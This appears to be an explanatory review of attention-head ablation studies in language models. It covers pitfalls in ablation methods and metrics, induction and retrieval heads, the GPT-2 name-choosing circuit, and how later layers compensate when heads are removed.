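Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, shows how easily an ordinary head ablation can go wrong. The audit covers all 144 heads of GPT-2 small on a copying task. Each prompt contains four random words, a full stop and the first three words again, and the correct continuation is the fourth word. (Researchers have traced this kind of copying to induction heads, which continue repeated sequences.)

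The first problem was a programming error in existing code. To remove a layer's first head, the code should stack the heads' result vectors, set the first 64 entries to zero, and then multiply by the output matrix. The faulty code set the first 64 entries to zero after that multiplication, when each entry already contained contributions from every head.

Two heads with one number each are enough to illustrate the difference. Let their results be 2 and 5:

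$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} 2 \\ 5 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 7 \\ -3 \end{bmatrix}$$

Removing the first head changes the 2 to 0, and the output becomes (5, −5). Setting the first entry of the output to zero instead gives (0, −3), which loses part of the second head's contribution and keeps part of the first's.

Across the 144 heads, the effects measured by the faulty and correct methods had a correlation of 0.057. The two methods' lists of the five most important heads had no head in common, as expected from two random lists. The faulty code ran normally and produced a ranking, so a researcher would have seen no sign of the error in its output.

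### Choosing what to measure

Huang's second problem was that accuracy could fail to show the effects of ablation. GPT-2 small copied the right word in 99.5% of cases. On a second task, adding two numbers up to 20, it got every answer wrong, so ablation could not lower its accuracy.

When accuracy is near 100%, it does not change if an ablation makes the model less confident in the right word but leaves that word ranked first. In the copying task, the average log-probability of the right word was −0.83 nats, which corresponds to a probability of 44%. If an ablation lowers that probability to 29% and no other word exceeds 29%, accuracy stays the same. Huang therefore ranked heads by how much ablating each one lowered the right word's log-probability.

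Log-probability also has weaknesses. Heimersheim and Nanda note that it hardly rises once the answer's probability is close to 100%, and that it cannot distinguish a head that promotes "Mary" over "John" from one that promotes names in general. Raw probability exaggerates effects near the middle of the scale. The same increase of 2 in an answer's log-odds can raise its probability from 27% to 73%, or from 0.7% to 4.7%.

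They usually trust the logit difference (LD) most, but it can count damage to the model as recovery. In the example with Paris and Rome, a patch that broke the model and left the two cities with equal scores would change LD from −4 to 0, which the formula counts as restoring half the effect. They advise also checking each answer's score separately.

### Large effects and specific effects

Huang chose the five heads whose removal did the most harm on 100 prompts and then tested them on another 100, because the top five of 144 noisy measurements are likely to be overestimates. The ranking was stable, with a rank correlation of 0.974 between the two sets.

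On the new prompts, removing one of the five heads lowered the log-probability by 0.412 nats on average. For comparison, Huang drew 1,000 random sets of five heads, and the average effect was 0.029 nats. Four of the five selected heads were in the first two layers, where damage can spread through the rest of the model, so Huang also drew sets of other heads from the same layers. Their average effect was 0.051 nats. None of the 1,000 sets in either comparison had as large an effect as the selected heads.

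The selected heads clearly matter for copying, but they might matter for every task. Huang subtracted each head's effect on addition from its effect on copying, which left an average of 0.139 nats. Removing these heads therefore also reduced performance on addition by about 0.27 nats. Random sets of heads scored at least as high on this measure of specificity 7.8% of the time. In a larger run with 500 prompts per task, specificity fell to 0.056 nats, and random sets matched it 27% of the time. The effect on copying was still large, but there was no good evidence that it was specific to copying.

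Addition was a weak control, because a model that gets every sum wrong may have no skill at addition to lose. The log-probability on addition could fall just because the model became worse at producing numbers after an equals sign. In DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of the model, the same procedure did find specificity of 0.492 nats. Huang used only zero ablation, so some of the measured effects may also be spoofing.

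Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested whether the components that matter for one task are specific to it, using six tasks and five newer models. For each task, they used an automatic method to select the most important attention heads and whole feed-forward layers. Ablating these components usually did more harm than ablating the same number of randomly chosen heads and layers. But ablating the components selected for a different task lowered accuracy almost as much as ablating the task's own, with an average difference of 0.7 percentage points. Mean ablation led to the same conclusions. A second selection method gave a difference of 5.4 points.

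Feed-forward layers may account for much of this overlap. In one model, 14 of the 17 components that all six tasks shared were feed-forward layers, which probably do work that every task needs. Small sets of heads can be more specific to one kind of task. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, removing the five heads lowered the mathematics score by 41% but scores on general tasks by only 1%. Removing five random heads lowered the mathematics score by 6%.

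### A checklist for ablation claims

Someone reading that a head "is responsible for" a behaviour can ask:

1. Did the code remove that head and nothing else? Huang's tests check that the other heads' results stay unchanged at the point of the edit, and that the original output returns when the edit is switched off.
2. What replaced the head's result, and does another replacement give a similar answer?
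3. Did the researchers test whether the head is necessary, sufficient to restore the behaviour, or both?
4. Did they remove heads singly or together, and did they retrain the model afterwards?
5. Could the measure have moved? Accuracy near 0% or 100% needs a continuous measure beside it.
6. Did they choose the head and measure its effect on different prompts?
7. How large is the effect of removing other heads, including heads from the same layer?
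8. Does the removal do less harm on other tasks that the model can actually perform?
9. How varied were the prompts? A head that matters for four-word lists may not matter for copying in ordinary text.

A head that passes all nine tests makes a specific contribution to the behaviour on those prompts. To find out what the head computes, researchers also have to examine what it reads, what it writes and which later components its output affects.

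## What have head ablations revealed about the procedures models follow?

For a few tasks, researchers have combined ablation with patching and parameter analysis to work out what particular heads do and how they pass information to each other.

### Induction heads

The best-known procedure continues a repeated sequence. If the text so far is "blue seven door blue", a model with the right pair of heads uses two steps to predict "seven" as the likely next token.

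1. At "seven", a head in an early layer attends to the token just before it and copies information about "blue" into the residual stream of "seven". Researchers call this a previous-token head.
2. At the second "blue", a head in a later layer forms a query that matches the key of any token that came straight after "blue". The key of "seven" matches, so the head attends to "seven" and raises its score. This is the induction head.

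The procedure needs at least two layers, because a head cannot use the output of another head in the same layer. It works for any tokens, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured this improvement as the loss at the 50th token minus the loss at the 500th. In models with two or more layers, it rose abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4, and induction heads formed in the same period. Models with one layer showed no such rise and formed no induction heads.

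Induction heads and in-context learning appear together during training but may have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues changed the design of the model. They let each token's key mix in the key of the token before it, which performs the function of the previous-token head. One-layer models then developed in-context learning too, and deeper models developed it earlier.

Olsson and colleagues also removed heads one at a time from trained models with up to six layers. In models with attention but no feed-forward layers, almost all in-context learning came from induction heads. In small models with feed-forward layers, removing induction heads also clearly reduced in-context learning, but some of that learning could depend on interactions between the two kinds of layer, which makes each head's share harder to measure. They did not ablate their large models, which had up to 13 billion parameters.

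| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with feed-forward layers | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Researchers identified the two-step mechanism from model parameters, not from ablation. In small attention-only models, they can check that the induction head computes its keys from the part of the residual stream where the previous-token head writes, and that attending to a token raises that same token's score. Olsson and colleagues could not do this analysis for models with feed-forward layers. They also saw signs of a second version in GPT-2, in which the earlier head copies the *position* of the previous "blue" and the later head moves one place forward from it. In *On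 the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) analysed how the parameters develop in a simplified transformer and found that the training time needed for an induction head to form grows with the square of the input length.

Some induction heads do more than copy. In the 13-billion-parameter model, one head that passed the test on random tokens also attended to the matching next word when the model translated between English, French and German. Another helped classify invented lines such as "purple frog" by whether they paired a colour or month with an animal or fruit. It gave about 65% of its attention to earlier lines of the right type. Olsson and colleagues suggest that these heads match similar meanings as well as identical tokens, but they found the examples by inspecting the heads' attention and direct effects on the output, without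 removing the heads.

### Do induction heads explain learning from examples?

In-context learning more commonly means inferring a task from a few examples in the prompt. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, big:", for example, a model infers that it should answer "small". It can't get this answer by copying what followed an earlier "big", because the prompt doesn't contain one.

Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output seems to encode the task. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's activation over many prompts for one task. They then inserted the average into prompts with shuffled answers and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. This form of patching selects heads that can restore the behaviour.

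The researchers then used mean ablation to test whether induction heads and function-vector heads were necessary in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Removing induction heads at first seemed to lower accuracy on tasks with ten examples. But heads that score high as one type also tend to score fairly high as the other, so the researchers repeated the test but spared the top 2% of function-vector heads. In models above a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially.

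The earlier ablations used a different measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, so this result does not refute them. By that measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with over 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Induction heads are also essential when a task consists of spotting repeated patterns. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) set these heads' output to zero while models predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, and a model with 3 billion did much worse, while removing the same number of random heads had little effect.

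A head's role can also change during training. Yin and Steinhardt found that many function-vector heads began as induction heads, and that no head changed in the opposite direction. They speculate that the simpler mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one.

### How GPT-2 chooses between two names

Induction heads also form part of a longer procedure. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The model gives "Mary" a higher score than "John" in 99.3% of such sentences, with an average logit difference of 3.56. To complete these sentences correctly, it would be enough to find the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the remaining one.

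The researchers identified a circuit of 26 heads in seven groups that roughly follows this rule.

| Group | Heads | Where they act | What they do in this sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | "went" | Record that "John" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | second "John" | Attend to the first "John" and pass on its position |
| Induction | 4 | second "John" | Attend to "went" and also signal where the first "John" was |
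| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | final "to" | Read these signals and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover | 2 | final "to" | Attend to "Mary" and lower its score |
| Backup name mover | 8 | final "to" | Raise the score of "Mary" mainly when the name movers are missing |

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using a method they call path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a version with three unrelated names, none repeated. They then replaced one head's signal to a chosen later component with its value from the second sentence, while the other heads kept their original values. If the logit difference fell, that connection mattered. They first found the name movers, then the heads that influence the name movers' queries, and so on back to the first layers.

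Ordinary ablation would probably have missed the name movers' importance. When Wang and colleagues removed all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because the backup heads took over.

Other steps needed other evidence. To check that name movers copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers multiplied the vectors for names by each head's parameters and converted the result into token scores. The original name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. To find out what the S-inhibition heads pass on, they patched in those heads' outputs from altered sentences. The resulting logit differences roughly followed the formula

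$$LD \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here p is 1 if the signal about the position of the first "John" is correct and −1 if it points to "Mary". The variable t is 1 if the signal about the name's identity is correct, 0 if it concerns an unrelated name, and −1 if it names "Mary". With both signals reversed, the formula gives −3.3 and the measured value was −3.16, so the model favoured "John" almost as strongly as it had favoured "Mary". The heads therefore mainly signal which position the name movers should not attend to, and to a lesser extent which name to avoid.

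### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues set three tests for the circuit as a whole. All three use mean ablation and take the averages over sentences with the same wording but three unrelated names.

Faithfulness requires the circuit to perform like the full model when every head outside it is ablated. The circuit's logit difference was 3.10, or 87% of the model's. But this is a weak test, because a smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer, with a logit difference within 0.1 of the full model's.

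Completeness is a stricter criterion than faithfulness, because a complete circuit should match the model whichever of the circuit's heads researchers remove from both. If a model has two separate mechanisms that can each perform the task, a circuit containing only one of them is faithful but incomplete. Removing that mechanism from both makes the circuit fail while the model still works. The 26-head circuit matched the model well when Wang and colleagues removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the most damaging sets, they found differences of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups, and the researchers could not explain what the circuit was missing.

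Minimality requires every head in the circuit to affect its performance, at least after some other heads have been removed. For example, removing the fourth S-inhibition head after the other three lowered the circuit's logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. Every head met this requirement, but removing some of them changed the circuit's logit difference by only about 1% of the model's.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to find a way to make the model fail. If GPT-2 finds the right name by detecting repetition, repeating both names should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the share of cases in which the model rated the wrong name as more likely from 0.7% to 23.4%. Repeating "John" instead lowered the share to 0.4%. They concede that someone could have thought of this test without knowing the circuit, but the result still supports their account.

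The circuit leaves out the feed-forward layers. Removing any one of these layers after the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together made the model prefer the wrong name on average. The 26 heads therefore depend on processing that the researchers did not explain.

The heads also work on other text. On repeated random tokens, two of the circuit's four induction heads were among the model's five strongest induction heads. Most of the name movers and backup heads raised the score of the correct next token, while the negative name movers lowered it. In the sentence about John, the induction heads attend to "went", but the circuit uses their output as a pointer to "John", not as a prediction that "went" comes next. What a head does on one kind of text therefore does not reliably show how the model uses it on another.

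### How firm is the figure of 87%?

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested this circuit with different but reasonable methods. Some gave scores above 100%, meaning the circuit preferred the right name more strongly than the full model did, and others gave scores below 0%.

Researchers must choose whether to ablate heads or connections. Ablating a head changes what every later component receives from it, while ablating a connection changes what only one of them receives. Wang and colleagues described their circuit in terms of connections but tested it by ablating heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated the connections outside the circuit at the specified tokens, the median score was well over 100%. Scores were lower when they replaced activations with values from another sentence instead of the mean, and lower again when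 they ablated heads at every token instead of only where the circuit does not use them.

The circuit's score also depends on whether the logit differences are averaged before or after they are converted to percentages. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one sentence and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5 for both the model and the circuit, a score of 100%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 200%, which average to about 138%. Miller and colleagues found that the real circuit's scores also varied widely between sentences, so a good average partly reflects errors that cancel out.

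Researchers have argued that the ablation method helps define the task. They illustrated this with a tiny transformer built from a known program that calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One connection in it carries only information about position. Setting the connection to zero removes that information, so the connection seems essential. Replacing it with its value on another input changes nothing, because positions are the same in every input. Three automatic methods for finding circuits seemed to make mistakes when judged against the connections needed under zero ablation, but all three were perfect when judged by the kind of ablation they used themselves.

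The same reasoning applies to the sentence about Mary and John, because mean ablation over sentences with three names preserves whatever information GPT-2 uses to predict that a name comes next. The 26 heads therefore explain how the model selects between names, but not how it predicts that a name comes next.

### Retrieval heads

In a long document, the answer to a question may be a single sentence among tens of thousands of words. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy such facts into the answer. They hid a sentence (the "needle") in a long, unrelated text and asked models about it. One needle was a tip about San Francisco, which was to have a sandwich in Dolores Park.

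A head copies a token, by their definition, if the model is producing a token from the needle and the head attends most strongly to that same token in the text. The retrieval score is the share of the needle that the head copies:

$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{\text{number of needle tokens the head copies}}{\text{number of tokens in the needle}}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, with texts of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens and needles at different depths. Between 3% and 6% of heads scored above 0.1, their threshold for a retrieval head. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) uses the same kind of score and aims to improve models' handling of long texts through these heads.

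The retrieval score measures only whether a head attends to the right word at the right time, so the causal evidence comes from ablation. In tests with new needles, removing the 50 highest-scoring heads, about 5% of the total, lowered every model's test score to below 50 out of 100. Removing 50 random heads did much less harm. When only the strongest retrieval heads were removed, models tended to give part of the answer, such as mentioning the sandwich but not the park. When more were removed, they gave fluent but false answers, such as going to the beach.

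In Mistral 7B, removing retrieval heads also lowered scores on questions about recent news articles, by 9.2% in one comparison and 23.1% in another, while removing random heads had no significant effect. When the model answered knowledge and mathematics questions directly, removing retrieval heads or random heads made little difference. But when it wrote out its reasoning first, removing retrieval heads made its performance considerably worse, and it often missed information in the question. Retrieval heads therefore seem to matter for any task in which the model must refer back to earlier text, including text it has just written.

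Fine-tuning mostly leaves these heads in place. The retrieval scores of a base model's heads correlated with those of its fine-tuned versions at above 0.8, while the correlation between different model families was below 0.1.

These experiments show that the heads are necessary for retrieval, but they explain less than the GPT-2 study does. Wu and colleagues did not trace which earlier components direct a retrieval head to the relevant sentence, so how the model connects a question to its answer remains unknown.

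### Rules or patterns in everyday reasoning?

Studdiford and Lupyan (2026), in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, used head ablation to study whether models reason about everyday events with abstract rules or with patterns tied to particular content. They gave 142 people and 46 language models short problems such as "The soup is on the table. Ali turns on the stove. The soup gets", with a choice between "warmer" and "colder". The soup is not on the stove, so it should get colder, but people and models both tended to get this wrong. Across all the problems, people were right 71% of the time.

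Details that should not matter had large effects on people's answers. In a follow-up with the same wording, 79% of people said that coffee on the table would get colder, but less than 1% said the same of stew. Models were also sensitive to such changes, and their errors partly matched people's.

To find the heads behind this behaviour, Studdiford and Lupyan made six variants of each problem. Three changed a relation that determines the answer, such as "north of" to "south of", and three changed only content that should be irrelevant, such as "painting" to "vase". They estimated how much patching in each head's activation from a variant would change the logit difference between the two answers. They classified heads as abstraction-sensitive if they responded more to changes of relation, and as content-sensitive if they responded more to changes of content.

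They then set growing numbers of heads to zero, up to half of all heads, starting with the most content-sensitive or the most abstraction-sensitive. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads from the rest, repeating the draw five times for each number. They mainly measured the correlation between the model's preference for the right answer on each problem and the share of people who got it right.

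In Google's Gemma 4 12B, removing just a few content-sensitive heads lowered this correlation. Over the whole curve, the correlation was about 0.20 lower than after removing abstraction-sensitive heads and about 0.21 lower than after removing random ones. Across 15 models, these differences were 0.14 and 0.12. Removing abstraction-sensitive heads affected the correlation about as little as removing random heads.

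This ablation result is good evidence that a model's resemblance to people depends on content-sensitive heads. It is weaker evidence about whether the model reasons by rules, because people's answers also vary with content. A model that stopped responding to irrelevant content would resemble people less even if it reasoned better.

Accuracy is a more direct test, but the results conflict. Across the 15 models, removing content-sensitive heads reduced the preference for right answers more than removing random heads did. In Gemma 4 12B, it reduced that preference less than removing random heads did, although the content-sensitive heads made the model's answers more human-like.

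The random control also does not account for layer depth. Content-sensitive heads tend to be in earlier layers, where damage can spread further, but Studdiford and Lupyan did not draw their random heads from the same layers, as Huang had done.

Studdiford and Lupyan accept that their results do not rule out abstract world models, since they found heads that respond to the structure of a problem. They also found that DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 got more answers right than people did (90% and 87%) and resembled people less. They did not examine the heads of either model, so it is unclear whether the better answers come from more abstract rules or from better patterns.

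## Why do models often keep working after an important head is removed?

Ablating an attention head changes the input to every later component, which may then change its own output. If these changes compensate for the missing head, the model's answer stays nearly the same, even if the head had been contributing strongly. Researchers call this self-repair.

Researchers measure how later components compensate for a removed head by distinguishing two effects. The *direct effect* is the change in the right answer's score when all other components keep their original outputs. The *total effect* is the change when later components respond to the removal, which is what an ordinary ablation measures. In the invented example below, head A raises the score of "Mary", head B in a later layer also raises it, and a later unit lowers it.

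| Contribution to the score of "Mary" | Intact model | Head A removed | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 3.0 | 0.0 | −3.0 |
| Head B | 0.5 | 2.3 | +1.8 |
| Later unit | −1.0 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Everything else | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Total | 5.0 | 4.6 | −0.4 |

Removing head A has a direct effect of −3.0 on the score but a total effect of only −0.4, so self-repair amounts to 2.6. A researcher with only the ablation result would class head A as minor, although it supplied more than half the score. Most of the repair comes from head B adding more to the score, and the rest from a unit subtracting less.

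### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

Wang and colleagues found self-repair in GPT-2 small. When they removed the three name mover heads, backup heads preserved most of the model's preference for the right name. They suspected that dropout was the cause, because switching off parts of a network at random during training favors redundancy.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found self-repair, in which later layers compensate for an ablated one, in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. On 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, they replaced the output of a whole attention layer with its output on other prompts, then measured how much each later layer contributed directly to the model's original top answer. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made layer 20 contribute much more, while the other attention layers'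 contributions barely changed.

A second response came from some late feed-forward layers, which normally lowered the top answer's score but lowered it less when the attention layer promoting that answer was ablated. In the middle of the model, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost score. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the ablated layer explained 92% of the variation in compensation across prompts, and nearly all the compensation came from feed-forward layers.

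### Normalisation and opposing units

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) ablated individual heads on ordinary text instead of factual prompts. For each head, they examined the 2% of tokens on which its direct effect was largest. In several model families, later components partly compensated for the loss of many heads, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes they overcompensated, so the right token scored higher after the ablation than before.

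One cause was layer normalisation, the rescaling step that simplified accounts of transformers leave out. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its length. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. The model then divides by a smaller number, S′, and every remaining contribution grows. If no other component responds, the change in the right token's score is

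$$\Delta\text{score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{direct}$$

Suppose the token's score is 12, the direct effect of removing the head is −0.5, and S is 2% larger than S′. The change is then 0.24 − 0.51 = −0.27. Nearly half the loss is offset, although no other head or unit changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treat this figure as a rough guide.

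Some of the repair has been traced to individual units that oppose earlier heads. If a head adds x to a score and a later unit responds by subtracting 0.7x, removing the head lowers the score by only 0.3x. For one head in Llama 7B, the most helpful of a layer's 11,008 units restored at least 10% of the head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. Which units helped depended on the prompt. In a small Pythia model, no unit was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

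Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single explanation. The effect of normalisation made them suspect that many cases are side effects of pushing activations outside their normal range, although they had first assumed that the repair was in some sense purposeful.

### Opposition in undamaged models

If later components already oppose earlier ones, we should be able to see this without ablating anything. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared the vectors that consecutive layers add to the residual stream. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, the similarity between neighbouring layers' vectors averaged about −0.2 over much of the model. For two random vectors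 in 4,096 dimensions, it would almost always be within 0.05 of zero.

A common cause could produce this pattern, so the researchers also changed the strength of one layer's output before the next layer read it. Doubling the output made the next layer oppose it more, and weakening it made the next layer oppose it less, in a nearly linear relationship. When they removed the output, some next layers added a vector pointing in the same direction as the missing output, which would look like repair in an ablation study.

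The opposition between neighbouring layers develops during training. It was absent from OLMo 7B after 5% of its training and had begun to appear by 21%. But it was also absent from GPT-2, where researchers first found backup heads, so it cannot fully explain self-repair.

### Ablation as a dose

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that self-repair mostly consists of opposition that was there before the ablation. They tested this by varying the signal gradually, because a single deletion gives only two measurements, one with the component and one without it. A later unit that switches on when the signal disappears can produce the same two measurements as one that responds in proportion to the signal all along.

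They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters whether statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two units, which they call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the model's preference for the right verdict. If a core unit's activation is a on one statement and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m, then setting the activation to v gives a dose of

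$$\lambda = \frac{2(v - m)}{a - a'}$$

The normal activation is a dose of +1 and the partner's activation is −1. At 0, the unit no longer distinguishes the two statements.

Any ordinary ablation of the unit corresponds to some dose. Suppose the activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4. Replacing 6 with a dataset average of 4.5 gives a dose of +0.25, and replacing it with 2.4 from some other false statement gives −0.8. Zero ablation gives −2, which is further from normal than the false partner's dose. A researcher who picks one of these methods does not control the dose, which varies from pair to pair. In the experiments, mean ablation produced doses with magnitudes up to 5.1 because the two activations in some pairs were close together.

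Ahmad and colleagues then measured what later components contributed at each dose. They replaced a component's activation with its activation on the partner statement, where the core had received the same dose, and recorded how far the margin between the right and wrong verdict fell. A positive contribution E supports the right verdict and a negative one opposes it. Their proposed law is a straight line:

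$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here "own" is the contribution that does not depend on the core's signal, and γ is how strongly the component responds to that signal. A component with negative γ is called a counterweight, and one with positive γ is called a relay. The table shows the fitted lines applied to three units.

| Unit | own | γ | E at dose +1 | E at dose 0 | E at dose −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
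| Counterweight in Mistral | −0.393 | −0.398 | −0.79 | −0.39 | about 0 |
| Counterweight in Qwen | −1.790 | −1.162 | −2.95 | −1.79 | −0.63 |
| Relay in Qwen | +0.149 | +0.049 | +0.20 | +0.15 | +0.10 |

Part of the Mistral unit's negative effect on the margin is proportional to the core's signal, so that part disappears when the signal is removed. The unit lowers the margin by 0.79 in the intact model but by only 0.39 without the core's signal. The 0.40 difference would appear as repair in an ablation study, although the unit has not taken on a new role.

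Of the 81 components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of these, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of the range over which a component's contribution varied, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation at the new doses, depending on the model.

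The model's weights partly predict how strongly a later component responds. γ tends to be larger in magnitude when the vector the core writes aligns more closely with the weights the component uses to read the residual stream (rank correlation between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models). This alignment does not predict the sign of γ, and it correlates with the component's contribution in the intact model about as well as it does with γ.

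### How far does the straight line go?

The count of 68 out of 81 is weaker evidence than it seems, because a component counted if its slope was reliably different from zero, however poorly the line fitted. For a few of the 68, the line explained about a tenth of the variation or less. A gentle curve also predicted the results at half doses better than the straight line did. The results still don't fit well with components that stay inactive until the core fails, since those would show a flat stretch followed by a rise.

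The researchers also selected components whose parameters link them to words such as "true", "false" or "lie", so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not hold for other components. All four models did the same task, which had a one-word answer. Most responses levelled off beyond a dose of −1, where the line no longer applied, and real ablations often give doses in that range.

Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the response in the units that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This is consistent with the earlier estimate of 30% because they replaced the core's signal with another realistic value, which, unlike deletion, does not necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream.

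The researchers repeated the test on the name-choosing circuit in GPT-2 small, using two name movers as the core. Of the circuit's ten heads in later layers, seven followed the law, all as counterweights. A negative name mover, a head that lowers the score of the name it attends to, had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. The steepest slope among the backup heads was −0.13, and two backup heads showed no reliable response. The second negative name mover had a curved response, which became straight when the researchers also controlled the first one.

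A backup head with a negative slope may still support the right name weakly in the intact model, and support it more as the name movers' signal fades. Ahmad and colleagues found that this relation already holds for small changes within the normal range, but they acknowledge that their results do not rule out components that are truly dormant until an ablation.

### Removing the circuit first

A dormant backup would be invisible to any method that examines components one at a time in the intact model. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, prove that such a head can have exactly the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant one. Their method therefore starts by removing the known circuit:

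1. Choose the heads to remove, such as the three name movers, and call them S.
2. Ablate each other head u in the intact model and measure how much the output changes.
3. Remove S, then ablate u as well and measure the further change.
4. Rank the heads by how much their effect has grown.

$$\text{score}(u) = \text{effect of } u \text{ without } S \; - \; \text{effect of } u \text{ with } S \text{ present}$$

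The effect is the variance of the changes in token scores, weighted by each token's probability in the intact model, so measuring it doesn't require the right answer. A head whose effect grows from 0.1 to 0.9 scores 0.8, while a head with an effect of 0.9 in both conditions scores 0, even though the second head matters more in the intact model.

In the GPT-2 circuit, removing the three name movers raised the direct contribution of the eight known backup heads from 0.57 to 1.68. The backup heads were therefore already contributing in the intact model, and their contribution grew as the researchers removed more name movers. This fits a gradual response better than an on/off switch.

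The method scored a backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. The figure fell to 40% when the researchers instead removed other sets of three heads that did similar damage at similar depths, so the result depended on which heads were missing. Holding normalisation fixed raised the original result from 94% to 98%, so rescaling had not created the signal.

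Gong and colleagues also tested whether the top eight heads carry out the repair. They removed the name movers but held these eight heads at their original outputs, so the heads could not respond to the removal. With only the name movers removed, the margin between the two names was 2.29. Holding the eight heads fixed lowered it by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for eight random heads, though the random result varied widely.

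Evidence from elsewhere is weaker. Across 12 tests covering four groups of heads, the score correlated positively with independently measured repair in 11, but the average correlation was only 0.12. In eight other models, adding the selected heads to an incomplete circuit for repeated sequences always worked better than adding random heads, and in five of the eight it also worked better than adding the next-strongest induction heads.

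A circuit that is faithful to the intact model may still be an incomplete explanation of a behaviour. Gong and colleagues tested completeness by removing the name movers from both the full model and a circuit without the backups. The resulting changes in margin differed by 0.47, and adding the eight selected heads to the circuit reduced the difference to 0.24. A complete account would need to specify which heads matter in the intact model and which matter after particular removals. With this method, researchers must identify the first group before they can find the second, and a different removal may expose different heads.

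### Why would training produce spare and opposing parts?

Ablation doesn't happen in ordinary use, so it isn't obvious why training would make models robust to it. McGrath and colleagues speculate that training occasionally breaks components, which would favor models with backups. Wang and colleagues suggest that negative name movers help a model hedge, because a confident wrong answer has a very high loss. Patrawala and colleagues propose that one layer adds several candidate interpretations and the next removes the wrong ones. For example, a layer might add both "thousand" and "million" at the token "202" in "1,808,202", and the next layer would cancel one. None of these studies tested its proposal directly.

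Rushing and Nanda favour the idea that many layers improve the same draft answer. Several heads may be able to move a name to the output, and the first to do so also changes the residual stream in a way that stops the others. If that head is removed, this change doesn't happen, so a later head moves the name instead. In support of this idea, they found that backup heads began to move names when given the residual stream that name mover heads normally read. However, previous-token heads and induction heads did not seem to have such backups.

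Unlike missing heads, damaged text is common in ordinary use. Garg and Beck (2026), in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, trained small attention-only models on undamaged number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8. The models could often predict the next number even after the researchers had deleted or replaced some of the earlier ones. Ablating half or even all of the heads in one layer left this ability nearly intact on average, so it did not depend on a particular set of heads in a single layer. (An average over layers could still hide one layer that matters.)

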